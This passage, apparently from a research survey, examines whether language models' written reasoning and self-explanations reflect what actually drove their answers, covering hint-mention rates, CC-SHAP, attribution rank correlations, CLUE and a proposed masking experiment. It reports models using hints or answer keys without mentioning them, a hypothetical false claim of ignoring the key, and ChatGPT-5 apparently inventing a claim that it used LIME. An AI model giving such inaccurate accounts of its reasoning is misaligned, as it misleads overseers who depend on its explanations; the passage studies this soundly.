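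That is weaker support than it looks, because the measure can only rise as *k* grows. A value of 0.9 is about what would result if each text had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, so someone who read a single explanation would usually not learn about the hint. The comparison between hints is better evidence. For the smaller models, extra samples hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares. Apparently, the models could report some influences occasionally and others almost never.

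These measurements are also uncertain, because the model that checked for mentions of the hint missed most of the real ones (31% recall), and most of the mentions it reported were not real (36% precision). Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions did not change.

Written reasoning deserves more trust when the model cannot reach the answer without it. When they had to answer directly, the models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* failed to combine two invented facts, such as whom Russ married and where that person was born. They did well when they could first write down the spouse's name. That name is the bridge entity, so the stated reasoning here very likely names something the answer depended on.

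But the same models could combine invented facts without writing out any steps when both facts were in the prompt. Interaction tests with two premises usually supply both facts this way, so the written steps there may be optional. Written reasoning is more likely to be informative when the task requires a long calculation. The survey by Pan and colleagues reports that chain-of-thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic, and does little for questions that depend on knowledge. Even necessary steps may leave out something that affected the answer, since a hint that the model never mentions could influence which calculation it writes out.

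### Attribution scores for the answer and the explanation

Some methods compare an answer with its explanation without anyone having to decide what the explanation cites. CC-SHAP, by Parcalabescu and Frank, works as follows:

1. Estimate each prompt token's Shapley value for the answer, and divide it by the sum of the absolute values of all the scores.
2. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results for each prompt token.
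3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists.

If *a* is the list for the answer and *e* the list for the explanation, the score is

Σ *a*_j · *e*_j / ( √Σ *a*_j² · √Σ *e*_j² ),

where each sum runs over the prompt tokens. It is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common, and it can be negative.

If we treat each sentence as one token, the answer-key example gives 0.05 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.86 for H. If the explanation depended mostly on the premises, with values of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the score would be 0.27. This low score would correctly suggest that the answer and the explanation depend on different parts of the prompt.

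The method does not check whether the explanation is true. Suppose the model had used the answer key but written, "I ignored the answer key." It would be unlikely to write this unless the prompt contained a key, so the explanation would depend strongly on H, as the answer does, and the score would be high even though the explanation is false.

Parcalabescu and Frank regard CC-SHAP and the earlier tests as measures of self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for a truthful explanation. Different parts of a model might produce the answer and the explanation, even if both depend on the same words. Consistency may not be necessary either, since a truthful explanation could be mostly about a technical term that barely affected the answer.

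One study applied CC-SHAP and seven other tests to 11 open models, with 100 examples per task. Average CC-SHAP scores in the main results ranged from −0.21 to 0.35, and larger models did not do consistently better. The other tests gave widely different results. On one task, between 1% and 65% of a Llama 2 model's explanations passed, depending on the test. This disagreement is a problem with the tests as well as with the models, which are old.

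*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to 428,000 explanations from two small Llama models. It compared how tokens ranked in importance for the answer and for the explanation. The average rank correlation was 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with a gradient-based method. The correlation was almost the same for correct and incorrect answers.

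They then trained the models to prefer explanations with higher scores. The improvement carried over to other question sets, but not from one attribution method to the other. A developer could therefore raise such a score without making explanations more truthful in general.

Another approach is to ask the model which features mattered. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) did this for models deciding whether two records describe the same thing. For some models, changing the features they rated as important did not necessarily change the answer. ChatGPT-5 claimed to have used LIME for its ratings, but the paper judges that it made this up afterwards. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares models' explanations with SHAP values on financial data.

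All these methods score features one at a time, so they could not test an explanation that says two premises were needed together.

### Comparing explanations with interactions directly

No published study appears to compare interactions measured by masking with the reasoning a model states. The closest is *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method called CLUE. CLUE identifies pairs of phrases that a model connects across a claim and two pieces of evidence, then prompts the model to explain its uncertainty in terms of the three strongest pairs.

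Even when the prompt listed the pairs to discuss, the explanations covered at most 44% of them on average. In the best case, 20% of the pairs they mentioned were not on the list, and in most cases around half or more were not. However, CLUE finds its pairs from attention weights, which show where information could flow inside the model but not how the output changes when a phrase is missing. Since the model was given the pairs, the 44% mostly measures how well it followed instructions.

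A second test in the same study is closer to the four-way comparison. Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs, measured how much each changed the model's uncertainty, and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. For ordinary explanations, the correlation between a word's influence and whether it was mentioned was slightly negative (−0.03 to −0.13). With the pairs supplied, it was positive but never above 0.10. The models therefore had little tendency to name the words that affected them most, though arbitrary adjectives are a difficult test.

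In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) built similar pairs into two older models, T5 and BART, and reported explanations up to 12% more faithful to the models' predictions. Their method can improve explanations, but it does not show whether a model's usual explanations match its interactions.

A direct comparison is feasible with prompts like the one about Ostrel:

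1. Write a few hundred questions about invented places. Each has two necessary premises, an irrelevant sentence and an answer key, plus a sentence about a second town and country that always stays visible.
2. Run the model on all 16 masked versions of each prompt, with new reasoning each time, and calculate the interactions.
3. Ask people who have not seen the interactions to mark which sentences the reasoning for the full prompt mentions, which it relies on, and which it claims to combine.
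4. Calculate what share of the large interactions the reasoning cites, and what share of the combinations it cites have large interactions.
5. Repeat the experiment without the key, and with a key that names the wrong country.

The key that names the wrong country would show whether the model follows the key or the premises. The version without a key would show whether the model can combine the premises. A model trained to follow a planted passage, like the one Zhang, Tang and colleagues produced for HotpotQA, would be a test case with a known shortcut.

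Noise would limit what the experiment could show about any one question. With 50 reasoning texts per prompt, log-odds near 3 have a standard error of about 0.7 if each text leads clearly to one answer. A three-way interaction calculated from eight such values has a standard error of about 1.9. Averages over many questions would be much more reliable.

The experiment also needs an outsider's guess as a baseline. A second model could read the full prompt and the first model's answer, then explain why the first model chose that answer. If this explanation matched the interactions equally well, the first model's own explanation would be no better than a guess. The answer key would make this a demanding test, since an outsider might well suspect that the first model had copied the answer from it.
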